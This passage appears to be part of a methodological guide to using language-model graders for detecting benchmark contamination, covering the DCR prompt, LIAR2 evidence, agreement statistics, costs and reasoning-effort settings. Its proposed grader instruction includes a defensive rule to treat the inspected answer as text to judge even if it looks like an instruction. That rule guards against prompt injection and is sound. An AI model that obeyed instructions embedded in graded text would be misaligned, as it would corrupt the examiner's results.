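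When two annotators disagree, a third person can decide the case. The examiner should keep the original verdicts, because agreement reached after discussion is not independent. Dropping the disputed answers leaves an easier set and makes the grader look more accurate than it is, so the results should include the number dropped.

An "unsure" option also needs care, because it can leave cases undecided. *Time Travel in LLMs* used for comparison an older detection method that had a third verdict, "suspicious", for models that described a dataset's format or other features without reproducing its entries. The older method gave this verdict for all 14 dataset splits tested on GPT-4.

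The sample size depends on what the examiner wants to estimate. If a grader's accuracy is around 85%, about 200 answers are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. Estimating a similar sensitivity with the same precision takes 200 contaminated answers, which means labeling about 1,000 random answers if 20% are contaminated. Balepur and colleagues avoided this problem by running a grader first, then sampling up to ten flagged and ten unflagged items from each dataset. Huang and colleagues also balanced their sample by the grader's verdicts. A balanced sample has a different base rate from the full set, so the examiner must weight the results back to the original proportions before reporting overall accuracy.

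These calculations assume that the answers are independent, which is false if many of them respond to the same question. In the DCR comparison, a grader that misinterpreted one question could be wrong on all 45 answers to it, which would lower its accuracy by 1.25 points. Once several models have answered a question, labeling answers to new questions usually adds more information than labeling more answers to the same one.

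## Writing the grader's instructions and choosing its evidence

The examiner has to put both the criterion and the evidence into the grader's prompt, because the grader has nothing else to use except what it learned in training. Human annotators who judge an answer about LIAR2 can look up the real dataset and ask each other what a criterion means.

### The DCR prompt

Xu and colleagues published the full prompt they gave their graders. It begins with a system message, which sets a model's task before the exchange starts. This message instructs the grader to assess whether an answer shows signs of benchmark contamination and defines each of the four levels in a sentence. A second message gives the level being tested, the question and the answer. The grader must reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with an object containing only "yes" or "no".

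The prompt is short and its replies are easy to count, but it omits most of what a person would want in order to grade the answer. It contains no real LIAR2 entry to compare the answer with and no worked examples. The grader can't answer "uncertain" and gives no reason for its verdict.

The prompt doesn't name the benchmark either. This matters most at L1, where the test questions deliberately avoid the benchmark's terms. A grader might read an answer about the difficulty of detecting fake news and have to decide whether the model has seen content related to "the benchmark", without being told that the benchmark is LIAR2.

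The level definitions also describe what a model was trained on, but not how to recognize this from an answer. The annotators had working rules for that, such as accepting approximately correct splits, but the grader received none of them.

At L3 the definition even conflicts with the experiment, because it covers only test items and the L3 material came from the training split. A grader that followed the wording strictly would answer "no" to a perfectly recited training entry, but the correct answer under the annotators' rule is "yes".

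### An answer the grader cannot check

Suppose two models answer the question about LIAR2's splits. The first gives 18,400 statements for training, 2,300 for validation and 2,300 for testing, which is correct. The second gives 16,000, 2,000 and 2,000, which is fabricated. Both answers are specific and follow the common 80/10/10 pattern.

The DCR prompt gives the grader no figures to check answers about LIAR2 against. The grader can say "yes" to both a correct recollection and an invention, which counts the invention as contamination, or "no" to both, which misses the recollection. It could also rely on its own memory, but this works only if it was trained on material about LIAR2, which came out in 2024. Even then, it might confuse the dataset with the older LIAR.

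We can estimate the damage by extending the earlier invented example, in which an exposed model states the correct splits 60% of the time and an unexposed model 1% of the time. We assume that the exposed model gives wrong figures 30% of the time and admits ignorance 10% of the time, and that the unexposed model gives wrong figures 69% of the time and admits ignorance 30% of the time.

A grader that has the right figures flags only the correct answers, so a "yes" still raises the probability of exposure from 20% to 94%. If the grader instead flags any confident set of figures, it flags 90% of the exposed model's answers and 70% of the unexposed model's, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. A "yes" then raises the probability only to 24%.

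The annotators had easy access to the right figures because two members of the DCR team, Cheng Xu and M-Tahar Kechadi, had created LIAR2. The graders didn't have these figures, but that can't have affected the grading of most answers, since the best grader matched 92% of the human labels without any reference.

### Comparing a completion with the real entry

The obvious remedy is to show the grader the real text. *Time Travel in LLMs* describes an early example from 2023. The researchers gave the model being tested the names of the dataset and split, along with the beginning of an entry, and asked it for the rest. GPT-4 then compared the model's ending with the real one and answered "yes" if they matched exactly or almost exactly.

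They tested 14 splits from seven datasets, with ten entries from each. They called a split contaminated if GPT-4 found at least one exact match or two near-exact matches, and two human experts applied the same rule. When the inspected model was also GPT-4, the grader agreed with the experts on all 14 splits, seven contaminated and seven clean. When the inspected model was GPT-3.5, the grader agreed with them on 13.

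GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts on 13 of 14 splits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the grader missed the only split they found contaminated, the test split of the news dataset XSum. A grader that always answered "clean" would have matched the experts equally often. The GPT-4 result is better evidence, but it measures agreement on whole splits, and a grader could misjudge several of the ten completions without changing the verdict on the split.

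The researchers also tried a method without a grader, which tested whether naming the dataset made the completions share more words with the real text. With ROUGE-L, a standard overlap score, the method matched the experts' judgments on 13 splits for GPT-4 but only seven for GPT-3.5. Completions that no person would call a match can still raise the overlap significantly, but a grader can reject them.

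The prompt for the GPT-4 grader included four labeled examples, all of them matches. The examples were also looser than the written rule, which required a precise match in sentence structure. In one, a sentence about Hotmail's storage limit was labeled a match even though "raised" had become "increased" and the subject had changed from Hotmail to Microsoft. An examiner who copies this design should add negative examples, especially completions that have the right topic but the wrong words.

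A model can match the real entry without having seen it before. In one case, GPT-4 had to write the second sentence of an entry. It was given the first sentence, which stated that Nicolas Cage's new son and Superman were both named Kal-el, and a label indicating that the second sentence follows from the first. The real second sentence was "Nicolas Cage's son is called Kal-el," and GPT-4 wrote "Nicolas Cage's new son is named Kal-el." The grader and the experts both rated this a near-exact match, but a model that had never seen the dataset could easily have written it. This is another reason to follow Anand's advice and leave at least 15 words for the model to fill in.

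Later work exposed a larger problem, which is that a model's completions may show no sign of contamination even when it trained on the text. Golchin and Surdeanu, who had also built the 2023 grader, applied it to 100 problems from GSM8K's training split. They understand from OpenAI's technical report that GPT-4 had trained on nearly all of this split. The completions and the grader together identified 2% of the problems, while their multiple-choice quiz identified up to 79%. The gap was similar for entries they had planted in training themselves. The grader was probably right about nearly all of the completions, which didn't resemble the real text, so changing the test question helped where a better grader would not have. The quiz doesn't need a grader, because a program can check a one-letter answer.

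Real entries are still the best evidence for answers that do contain recalled text. Graders that look for memorized code in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, can use the original human-written fix (the "gold patch") in the same way. The main drawback is that sending items from an unpublished benchmark to a commercial grader discloses them to the company that runs it, which may cause the contamination that the check is supposed to find. This doesn't apply to LIAR2, which is public.

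### Searching the web for evidence

A grader can also use search results as evidence. Balepur and colleagues designed BenchMarker's contamination grader to do this, but it judges whether a benchmark item is online, not whether a model's answer shows signs of exposure to that item.

BenchMarker sends the question and its correct answer to a search service, then gives the resulting pages to a language model. The model must use only those pages and choose one of four results:

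- the question and its answer both appear, word for word or nearly so
- the question appears without the correct answer
- the pages contain enough information to work out the answer
- the pages contain nothing useful

It also lists the pages that support its choice and explains the decision briefly.

On 229 items with human labels, the best combination was Google search with GPT-5. Its accuracy was 0.71, its kappa 0.44 and its precision 0.86, so the annotators had also found 86% of the flagged items online. With Brave search, GPT-5's accuracy was only 0.54, the same as flagging every item would give.

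The published scores are detailed enough to work out the counts behind them (which put the precision at 0.85).

| Method | Online items flagged (of 123) | Other items flagged (of 106) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect grader, Google results | 78 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Flag if Google returns anything | 78 | 17 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, Google results | 69 | 12 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5, Brave results | 20 | 2 | 0.54 |
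| Flag every item | 123 | 106 | 0.54 |

The main limit was retrieval. Google's service returned no pages for 45 of the 123 items that the annotators had found online. GPT-5 missed 54 items, presumably those 45 and nine others for which it had pages, though some of those pages may not have contained the item. Balepur and colleagues found that Google's programming interface returns only some of the results that public search engines show, and the annotators had used four public engines.

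The choice of search service affected accuracy more than the choice of grader. Switching search services changed GPT-5's accuracy by 17 percentage points. With Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 0.70 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.69, both within about two points of GPT-5's.

GPT-5 was slightly less accurate than simply flagging every item for which Google returned any results. By reading the pages, it removed five false alarms but lost nine correct detections. Balepur and colleagues kept GPT-5 anyway because its explanations helped them find errors. They also tried searching public collections of training text for the exact question, without a grader, but kappa never rose above 0.08.

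An examiner who has the benchmark should paste the relevant entry into the prompt, since a search may fail to find it. Search is more useful for judging how obscure a detail is. If a model correctly calls a LIAR2 claim false and adds who made it and when, the examiner can check whether news sites also carry those details. If they do, the answer is weak evidence of exposure to LIAR2. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that a detail is rare, since Google's service returned nothing for more than a third of the items that were online.

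### Binary, graded and numerical verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict fits the DCR formula directly and has the same form as the human labels, which makes agreement easy to measure. But a perfect recitation and a borderline resemblance both count as 1.

Graded verdicts such as BenchMarker's four results preserve that difference. The examiner can collect them and decide later whether, for example, a question found without its answer should count as contamination. But the rule for converting grades into "yes" and "no" must be explicit. Balepur and colleagues count exact or nearly exact matches as contamination in their main text, but list "partial match" and "no match" as the contaminated results in an appendix. This is almost certainly a slip, but anyone who implemented the appendix's rule would reverse the clearest verdicts.

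An "uncertain" option would have been useful in the splits example, because the grader lacked the figures. The examiner has to decide in advance how to count such verdicts. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, the older method's score depended on this choice, because it called every GPT-4 split "suspicious". The method matched the experts on none of the 14 splits if that label counts as neither contaminated nor clean, and on nine when the researchers read it in whichever way gave the best score.

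A probability or confidence score would let the examiner set a threshold, and raise it if false accusations are the greater worry. The scores are useful only if verdicts with higher scores are more reliable, which depends on the model. Balepur and colleagues asked open-weight models for a confidence from 1 to 10 when judging whether exam questions were badly written. For Cohere's Command R, kappa was 0.37 over all verdicts and 0.67 over the 31% with a confidence of 10. For Qwen-3 4B, kappa fell from 0.31 to 0.13 on the most confident verdicts. Gemma-3 27B gave a confidence of at least 9 in 99% of cases, with a kappa of 0.02.

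The pattern may differ for contamination grading, so an examiner should compare confidence scores with human labels before relying on the scores. Until then, a binary verdict with a narrowly defined "cannot tell" option is safer.

### Separate calls, reasons and repeated votes

Xu and colleagues put all four level definitions in every call but ask for a verdict on only one level. This suits the test sheet, where most questions target a single level. The questions shared by L3 and L4 could be graded in two separate calls. A grader could return all four verdicts at once for little extra money, but the formula would usually use only one of them, and the grader's verdict on one level might influence its verdict on the next.

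BenchMarker checks each item for writing errors with 19 calls, one for each rule. Each call includes a definition, three examples that break the rule and three that don't. A full run costs 10 to 15 cents per item with Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because of these calls.

Checking each rule in a separate call shows which rules a grader can apply. Command R's kappa was 0.94 for spotting the option "none of the above", but 0.09 for noticing that the correct answer combines elements repeated in the wrong ones. Graders did best on rules they could check from the surface of the text. A contamination criterion is therefore likely to work better as a comparison ("do these counts match?") than as a general question about exposure.

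Language models write their replies in order, so a reason can influence a verdict only if it comes first. BenchMarker's grader gives its result before its explanation, so the explanation can help a person check the verdict later but can't change it. The order matters less for reasoning models such as o3-mini and GPT-5, which work through a problem before they write the reply. For other models, putting the reason first adds nothing to the reply except the reason itself.

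The reason a grader gives for its verdict doesn't prove how the grader reached it. Quotations are more useful because a program can check that the quoted words appear in the answer and the reference.

**Repeated votes.** Voting helps when graders make different mistakes. If three graders each independently get 15% of answers wrong, their majority vote is wrong on only about 6%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority vote is still wrong on 15%.

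Missing evidence tends to produce shared mistakes, and running a grader five times will not supply the LIAR2 figures it lacks. Even when the models had the evidence they needed, combining their votes could add little. In the test on badly written questions, the best trio of open-weight models reached a kappa of 0.391, compared with 0.376 for Command R alone. The money is probably better spent on supplying a reference, with extra votes only for answers that remain borderline.

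### An improved instruction

The evidence has to fit the question. For LIAR2, an examiner could supply the following:

| Test question | Evidence in the prompt | What the grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| How large are the splits? | The real counts and an allowed margin | Whether all three counts fall within the margin |
| Complete this half of an entry | The missing half | Whether the wording matches almost exactly |
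| Write a statement in LIAR2's format | The most similar real entries, found by a search of the dataset | Whether the statement copies one of them |
| Is this obscure claim true? | The full entry and other web pages about the claim | Whether the answer adds a detail that is rare outside LIAR2 |

The L1 question about Trump is missing because no reference entry could make its answer informative. The question "Is this statement in LIAR2?" is also missing, because a program can check the reply against the dataset.

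The instruction can then follow these steps. It is untested as a whole, so the examiner should first try it on the annotators' practice answers.

1. Let a program settle exact copies, quiz letters and other answers that need no interpretation. Send only the rest to the grader.
2. Name the benchmark and one contamination level, and give the annotators' criterion for that level in the same words they used.
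3. Add the evidence from the table. Tell the grader to rely on it and to ignore anything it remembers about the benchmark.
4. Include labeled examples of a clear "yes", a clear "no" and a borderline case on each side. Take them from the practice answers.
5. Enclose the inspected model's answer in tags, and tell the grader to treat everything inside them as text to judge, even if it looks like an instruction.
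6. Have the grader quote the parts of the answer that match the evidence and list the parts that differ. Then have it note whether the match could come from general knowledge or from the wording of the question.
7. Ask for the verdict last: "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Reserve "cannot tell" for missing or contradictory evidence, and pass those answers to a person.

With a margin of 5%, the invented splits of 16,000, 2,000 and 2,000 now get a "no", because each count is 13% too low. The correct splits get a "yes". An answer that gives only the proportions 80/10/10 gets a "no". But an answer that LIAR2 has about 23,000 statements, split 80/10/10, should count as a "yes", because the three counts follow from the total, which is hard to guess. This answer would make a good borderline example for step 4.

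## Accuracy and cost against human labels on 3,600 answers

Xu and colleagues tested two OpenAI models as graders, gpt-4o-mini (a cheap model from July 2024) and o3-mini (a reasoning model from January 2025). Both graded the same 3,600 answers, which came from the 45 model variants each answering the 80 LIAR2 questions once. Accuracy means agreement with the human labels.

| Grader | Total cost | Cost per answer | Accuracy | Disagreements with human labels |
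|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-4o-mini | $0.41 | 0.01 cents | 68.17% | 1,146 |
| o3-mini, effort not stated (probably low) | $12.48 | 0.35 cents | 83.36% | 599 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | $40.37 | 1.12 cents | 87.22% | 460 |
| o3-mini, high effort | $86.02 | 2.39 cents | 92.25% | 279 |

The paper gives only the total costs and the accuracies, and the other two columns are calculated from them. It doesn't label the effort setting in the first o3-mini row, but the setting is probably low, because the paper mentions three reasoning modes and calls the other two medium and high.

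The four runs cost $139 in total. At its best setting, o3-mini disagreed with the annotators on about one answer in 13, or roughly six of the 80 answers from each variant. The cheaper gpt-4o-mini disagreed on nearly one in three. Xu and colleagues call o3-mini's performance solid "but not absolutely reliable" and conclude that language models could potentially replace manual checking. They also suggest a much smaller model, such as BERT, could do the job, but they didn't test one.

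### What the human work would cost

Xu and colleagues don't put a price on the human work, but their time estimate implies roughly 15 to 60 hours for the nine models. At five minutes per test question, 20 questions take 100 minutes for one model and its variants. The total is 15 hours if those 100 minutes cover all four contamination levels, or 60 hours if they cover only one.

The 60-hour figure is more plausible than the 15-hour one. The team ran every question three times on every variant, for a total of 10,800 attempts. Fifteen hours would leave five seconds per attempt, including the time to write the questions and run the models, while 60 hours would leave 20 seconds. But 60 hours may be somewhat too high, since the team apparently used the same 80 questions for all nine models and had to write them only once.

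We can use the median hourly wage for computer and information research scientists in the United States, which was $67.74 in 2024 according to government data in O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. A tenth of them earn $38.78 or less, and a tenth earn $111.60 or more. Market rates for expert annotators are similar. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI projects, advertises $55 to $80 an hour in its job listing *STEM PhDs and Technical Domain Experts* and claims an average of $86 across its experts (Fortune, 2026).

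At the median wage, the whole manual procedure would cost about $1,000 to $4,100. This includes writing the questions and collecting the answers, which people still have to do when a model grades. The $86 for o3-mini at high effort covers only the judging, so the two costs are not directly comparable.

The judging alone is harder to price, because the DCR estimate doesn't separate it from the rest. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), a study of how well language models mark trivia answers, offers a comparison. The study put 400 questions to nine models, and people marked the 3,600 answers against reference answers in about 10 hours, or 10 seconds per answer. At the same speed, reading all 10,800 DCR attempts would take 30 hours.

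| Human work | Hours | At $38.78 an hour | At $67.74 | At $111.60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole procedure, short estimate | 15 | $582 | $1,016 | $1,674 |
| Whole procedure, long estimate | 60 | $2,327 | $4,064 | $6,696 |
| Judging 3,600 answers | 10 | $388 | $677 | $1,116 |
| Judging all 10,800 attempts | 30 | $1,163 | $2,032 | $3,348 |

By this estimate, o3-mini at high effort costs about an eighth as much as a researcher judging the same 3,600 answers. The model costs 2.39 cents per answer, which buys 1.3 seconds of the researcher's time at about 1.9 cents per second, too little for anyone to read and judge an answer. The real gap may be wider, because checking for signs of exposure probably takes longer than marking trivia answers. The estimate also counts only wages, not employers' other costs, such as benefits.

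The grader didn't replace all of the reading in this experiment, because somebody first picked the best of the three attempts at each question and the grader judged only that one. Having the grader judge all three would avoid that step and cost about $258 at high effort.

Using a grader saves little when the examiner is testing a single model. Judging 80 answers by hand would take about 13 minutes at the trivia speed, or $15 of the examiner's time, while the grader would cost $1.91. Writing 80 good test questions takes far longer than judging the answers. The grader saves a useful amount of money only when the examiner has many models or repeated attempts to check.

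### Accuracy without the class balance

The most important missing figure is the base rate, the share of the 3,600 answers that the annotators labeled contaminated. If they labeled 1,146 answers "yes" and 2,454 "no", a grader that always answered "no" would match 68.17% of the labels, the same share as gpt-4o-mini, but detect no contaminated answers. If the counts were reversed, a grader that always answered "yes" would have the same accuracy.

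Xu and colleagues don't report kappa, and accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate it, because kappa also depends on how often the annotators and the grader each said "yes". If both labeled 20% of the answers as contaminated, for example, chance agreement would be 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and o3-mini at high effort would have a kappa of (0.9225 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.76.

| | 50% contaminated | 30% contaminated | 20% contaminated |
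|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Kappa, gpt-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Kappa, o3-mini, probably low effort | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Kappa, o3-mini, medium effort | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Kappa, o3-mini, high effort | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

At all three base rates, o3-mini at high effort does much better than chance. For gpt-4o-mini, agreement beyond chance ranges from modest to practically none. Thakur and colleagues recommend a similar measure, Scott's pi, which calculates chance agreement from the average of the two judges' rates of "yes". It equals kappa when those rates are equal, so the table would be the same.

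The DCR factors give a loose lower limit for the base rate of contamination. Under the published rules, a factor can exceed 50% only if at least one level has a contamination score above 0.5, which means at least 11 "yes" labels among 20 answers. On LIAR2, 21 of the 45 variants had a factor above 50%. If the factors came from the same labels as the grader comparison, at least 231 (21 × 11) of the 3,600 answers, or 6.4%, were contaminated.

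This limit is too low to show that any grader did better than one that always answered "no". Such a grader could still have reached 93.6% accuracy, above the best result in the experiment. The true base rate is probably much higher, because a quarter of the questions were at L1, where familiarity with the topic alone counted as contamination, and most of the larger models could show that familiarity.

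### Where the disagreements fall

Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between contamination levels. Each level has 900 of the 3,600 answers, so in the most extreme case, with all 279 disagreements at high effort in one level, the grader would be 69% accurate there and perfect on the other three. The published results don't rule this out. Accuracy probably varies somewhat between levels, because a grader can recognize general knowledge about politics from the answer itself but can't check LIAR2's split sizes without the figures.

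*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found a difference of this size on another task, in which models judged whether answers were accurate. At low reasoning effort, the models were right 96.4% of the time overall but only 64.5% on one subset of the benchmark, which accounted for 500 of their 644 errors.

The direction of the errors also affects the examiner's contamination score. Wrong "yes" and wrong "no" verdicts largely cancel if they are equally common, but they bias the score if nearly all of them go one way. For a level with 20 answers, the 16.64% error rate in the first o3-mini row means about three wrong verdicts, which could move a score of 0.50 to about 0.67 or 0.33, or leave it almost unchanged.

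Thakur and colleagues found a large bias of this kind in one of their graders, Llama 3 8B. It agreed with the human markers on well over 80% of answers on average, but it scored the 13B chat version of Llama 2 at 82.75%, while the human score was 56.5%. The grader was lenient, which distorts a score most when the model being graded makes many mistakes. Similarly, a contamination grader that answers "yes" too easily would overstate contamination most for a model that had never seen the benchmark.

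Xu and colleagues could have shown both patterns with a table for each level that counted the correct and incorrect "yes" and "no" verdicts. Sensitivity, specificity and kappa could have been calculated from the same counts.

The comparison covers only LIAR2, although the annotators also judged answers about the movie reviews in SST-2 and the math problems in GSM8K, so testing the graders on those benchmarks would have required no new human work. The LIAR2 accuracies may not carry over to either one, because a completed GSM8K problem has numbers that a grader can compare and a short movie review provides much less information.

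### Eighty questions and the margin of error

If the 3,600 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error around 92.25% would be small:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9225 \times 0.0775}{3600}} \approx 0.009$$

This is about 0.9 percentage points. For gpt-4o-mini, the same formula gives 1.5 points.

The 3,600 answers are not independent, because there are 45 for each of the 80 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for model evaluations, recommends standard errors that account for this kind of grouping. If the results for each question were perfectly correlated, its 45 answers would count as a single observation.

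*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for the effect. The variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

where n is the number of answers per question, here 45, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's results on answers to the same question. With a correlation of 0.1, for instance, the factor is 1 + 0.1 × 44 = 5.4. The 3,600 answers are then worth only 667 independent ones.

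| Correlation within a question (ρ) | Equivalent independent answers | Margin around 92.25% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3,600 | ±0.9 points |
| 0.1 | 667 | ±2.0 points |
| 0.3 | 254 | ±3.3 points |
| 1 | 80 | ±5.9 points |

Xu and colleagues don't report the correlation, so the true margin is unknown. The correlation is unlikely to be zero, because a grader that lacks the evidence for a question lacks it for all 45 answers to it. A margin of two to three points seems a fair guess.

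Anyone with the individual verdicts could calculate the margin directly by working out the grader's accuracy on each of the 80 questions and taking the standard deviation. If that were 15 points, the standard error would be 15 / √80, or about 1.7 points, and the margin would be about 3.3 points.

The answers are also clustered by model, because each original model and its four variants share most of what they learned. This is harder to correct for than clustering by question, because there are 80 questions but only nine original models. *GYROval* cites a common rule that cluster-based methods need about 50 clusters and tend to understate the error with fewer. Seven of the nine models also belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so the results are weak evidence of how a grader would handle answers from models with a different style.

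These margins cover only the error that comes from the choice of questions and answers. A grader may also give different verdicts when it judges the same answer twice. Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their figures suggest that they ran each setting once. All four accuracies correspond to a whole number of matches out of 3,600 (2,454, 3,001, 3,140 and 3,321). Only 36% of two-decimal percentages correspond to a whole number, so if the accuracies were averages over several runs, the chance of all four doing so would be only about 2%. A second run at each setting would have cost another $139 and shown how stable the verdicts are.

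### Newer graders

No later study appears to have repeated this comparison. The figures therefore describe graders from 2024 and early 2025, which are several generations old.

The most similar grader is in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two open models. It compares a training sample with a benchmark question and decides whether training on the sample would give an unfair advantage. Three of its labels count as contamination: the sample copies the question, the sample paraphrases it, or solving the sample yields the benchmark's answer. Because this grader is given both texts, it doesn't need to infer exposure from a model's answers. But it requires the training data, and its accuracy would not show how well a model can judge answers.

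Current models would probably agree with the DCR annotators more often than o3-mini did. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, accuracy at low effort ranged from 94.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 97.9% for gpt-oss 120b, an open-weight model. Those models were judging whether answers are accurate, which is usually a better-defined task than looking for signs of exposure. Some of the 279 disagreements may also be mistakes by the annotators, so even a better grader might not remove them all.

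Newer graders aren't necessarily cheaper. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6 at low effort costs about $12 per 1,000 judgments on its test tasks. At that rate, 3,600 judgments would cost about $43, slightly more than o3-mini at medium effort. The price for DCR answers could differ, since it depends on prompt length and how much the model reasons before answering.

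## Choosing a reasoning-effort setting

A model such as o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it replies, and the effort setting controls roughly how much it writes. The customer pays for this reasoning but usually doesn't see it. OpenAI released o3-mini with three effort settings so that developers could have it "think harder" about complex problems or answer faster.

OpenAI charges one rate for input tokens and another for output tokens, and counts hidden reasoning as output. These rates are the same at every effort setting, so higher effort costs more only because the model writes more. In *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical-reasoning puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote an average of 472 reasoning tokens at low effort, 1,218 at medium and 3,287 at high. The rest of its output stayed below 50 tokens.

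The same setting name doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning across models. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 1,786 reasoning tokens on the same puzzles at low effort, more than Sol wrote at medium. Some newer models have settings from "none" to "max", and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of AI agents, notes that what each name means depends on the model.

### Tokens per answer in the DCR comparison

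Xu and colleagues report what they paid but not how many tokens the graders used, which we can estimate from list prices. At launch, o3-mini cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The price guide *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026) lists gpt-4o-mini at $0.15 and $0.60.

The gpt-4o-mini bill gives the length of the input, because that model does no hidden reasoning and its reply was a JSON object of about ten tokens. It cost $0.000114 per answer, which pays for those ten tokens and about 720 tokens of input. If o3-mini received the same 720 tokens, its input cost about $0.0008 per answer, and the rest of the bill paid for output. At high effort, the number of output tokens per answer was about

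$$\frac{0.02389 - 720 \times 0.0000011}{0.0000044} \approx 5{,}250$$

The same calculation gives about 2,400 tokens at medium effort and 600 in the unlabeled o3-mini row. These figures assume that Xu and colleagues paid full list prices. If they received a discount, the true counts would be higher.

The estimate also helps identify the unlabeled row. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, lists medium as the default effort (*OpenAI: o3 Mini*, 2025). If the researchers had left the setting blank, this run should have used about as many tokens as the medium one. It used a quarter as many, so it was most likely run at low effort.

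### The price of each disagreement removed

The total bill is less useful for choosing a setting than the extra cost of each step up.

| Step | Extra cost | Accuracy gained | Disagreements removed | Cost of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-4o-mini to o3-mini, probably low | $12.07 | 15.19 points | 547 | 2.2 cents |
| Probably low to medium | $27.89 | 3.86 points | 139 | 20.1 cents |
| Medium to high | $45.65 | 5.03 points | 181 | 25.2 cents |

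Replacing gpt-4o-mini was the best value. Each further disagreement cost about ten times as much to remove, though 25 cents pays for only about 13 seconds of a researcher's time at the median wage.

Accuracy had not leveled off at high effort. The step from medium to high gained more points than the step to medium, and it removed 39% of the remaining disagreements, compared with 23%. This is not enough to show that gains accelerate, because the two steps differ by only 42 answers and each test question has 45. A single question that o3-mini began to interpret correctly at high effort could account for the whole difference.

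### Why more thinking might help

Xu and colleagues don't describe which mistakes the higher settings corrected, so any explanation is conjecture. A plausible one is that extra reasoning helps the grader separate general knowledge from knowledge of the benchmark. At a lower setting, the grader might treat any specific detail about an obscure LIAR2 claim as a sign of exposure, without considering whether the detail could have come from news reports.

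Longer reasoning could also help the grader apply the right definition, since the prompt defines all four contamination levels but the grader has to judge only one. Comparing the answer with each part of that definition should make the grader less likely to confuse L3 with L4.

More reasoning can't supply a fact the grader never learned. Even at high effort, o3-mini correctly answered only 13.8% of the basic factual questions in SimpleQA, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article on its release. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, scored 39%. When the grader is checking an answer about the sizes of LIAR2's splits, adding the real sizes to the prompt would take a few dozen tokens and probably help more than thousands of tokens of reasoning.

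### Evidence from other grading tasks

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that take several linked steps to answer, reports the result most like the DCR one. When a model labeled the same responses at different effort levels, it agreed with the human labels 97.88% of the time at low effort, 97.96% at medium and 99.07% at high. Raising effort from low to medium made almost no difference, but raising it to high removed more than half of the disagreements.

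Gains can be larger when the grader starts with little or no reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, and found that thinking raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and took 4.5 times as much computation as thinking.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a grader that looks for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. With the same prompt, the grader scored 0.546 on 151 test pairs without reasoning and 0.669 at high effort. The researchers had found the prompt through an automatic search that tested every candidate without reasoning. They point out that a candidate could therefore contain instructions that the grader was unable to follow without reasoning. This matters for contamination prompts that ask a grader to quote matching passages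 and consider other explanations. An examiner should test such a prompt at the effort level planned for the actual grading.

In other studies, more reasoning effort did not improve agreement with human graders. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had models mark 200 olympiad proofs as pass or fail, with a correct solution for reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and 10,400 at high. The cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61, but agreement with the human graders was 84.0% both times. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes canceled out. By contrast, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, tested on another sample of proofs, improved from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting.

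*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared low and medium effort in ten models that checked 600 answers against a reference. The setting changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 points, and the researchers recommend low effort as one way to save money. However, their test could show little difference between the settings, because the correct verdict for 553 of the 600 items was defined as the one that at least 90% of the grader designs had chosen. Most graders were therefore right on these items by definition. The researchers also didn't test high effort, which brought the larger gain in the DCR comparison.

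A broader test gives little reason to pay for high effort. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 5,003 judgments from each of three inexpensive models, on material ranging from chemistry answers to learners' essays. They compared medium and high effort on nine sets of human-labeled items. High effort raised the cost by 25% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 33% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 108% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models beat a far cheaper classifier by a statistically significant margin in 2 of 27 comparisons at high effort and 4 of 27 at default settings.

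The type of task explains some of these differences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning Is Not Free*, 2026) had Qwen3 models of three sizes choose the better of two responses, with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped most in math and coding, where the grader has to check intermediate steps. It made little difference on knowledge and safety questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the failures, the model's reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations.

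Some contamination grading tasks involve checking, such as comparing three counts with a reference or finding where a completion departs from the real entry. Deciding whether a claim is obscure depends mostly on knowledge. I expect higher reasoning effort to help more with checking, though comparisons may be easy enough for low effort once the reference is in the prompt.

### The same job at late-2026 prices

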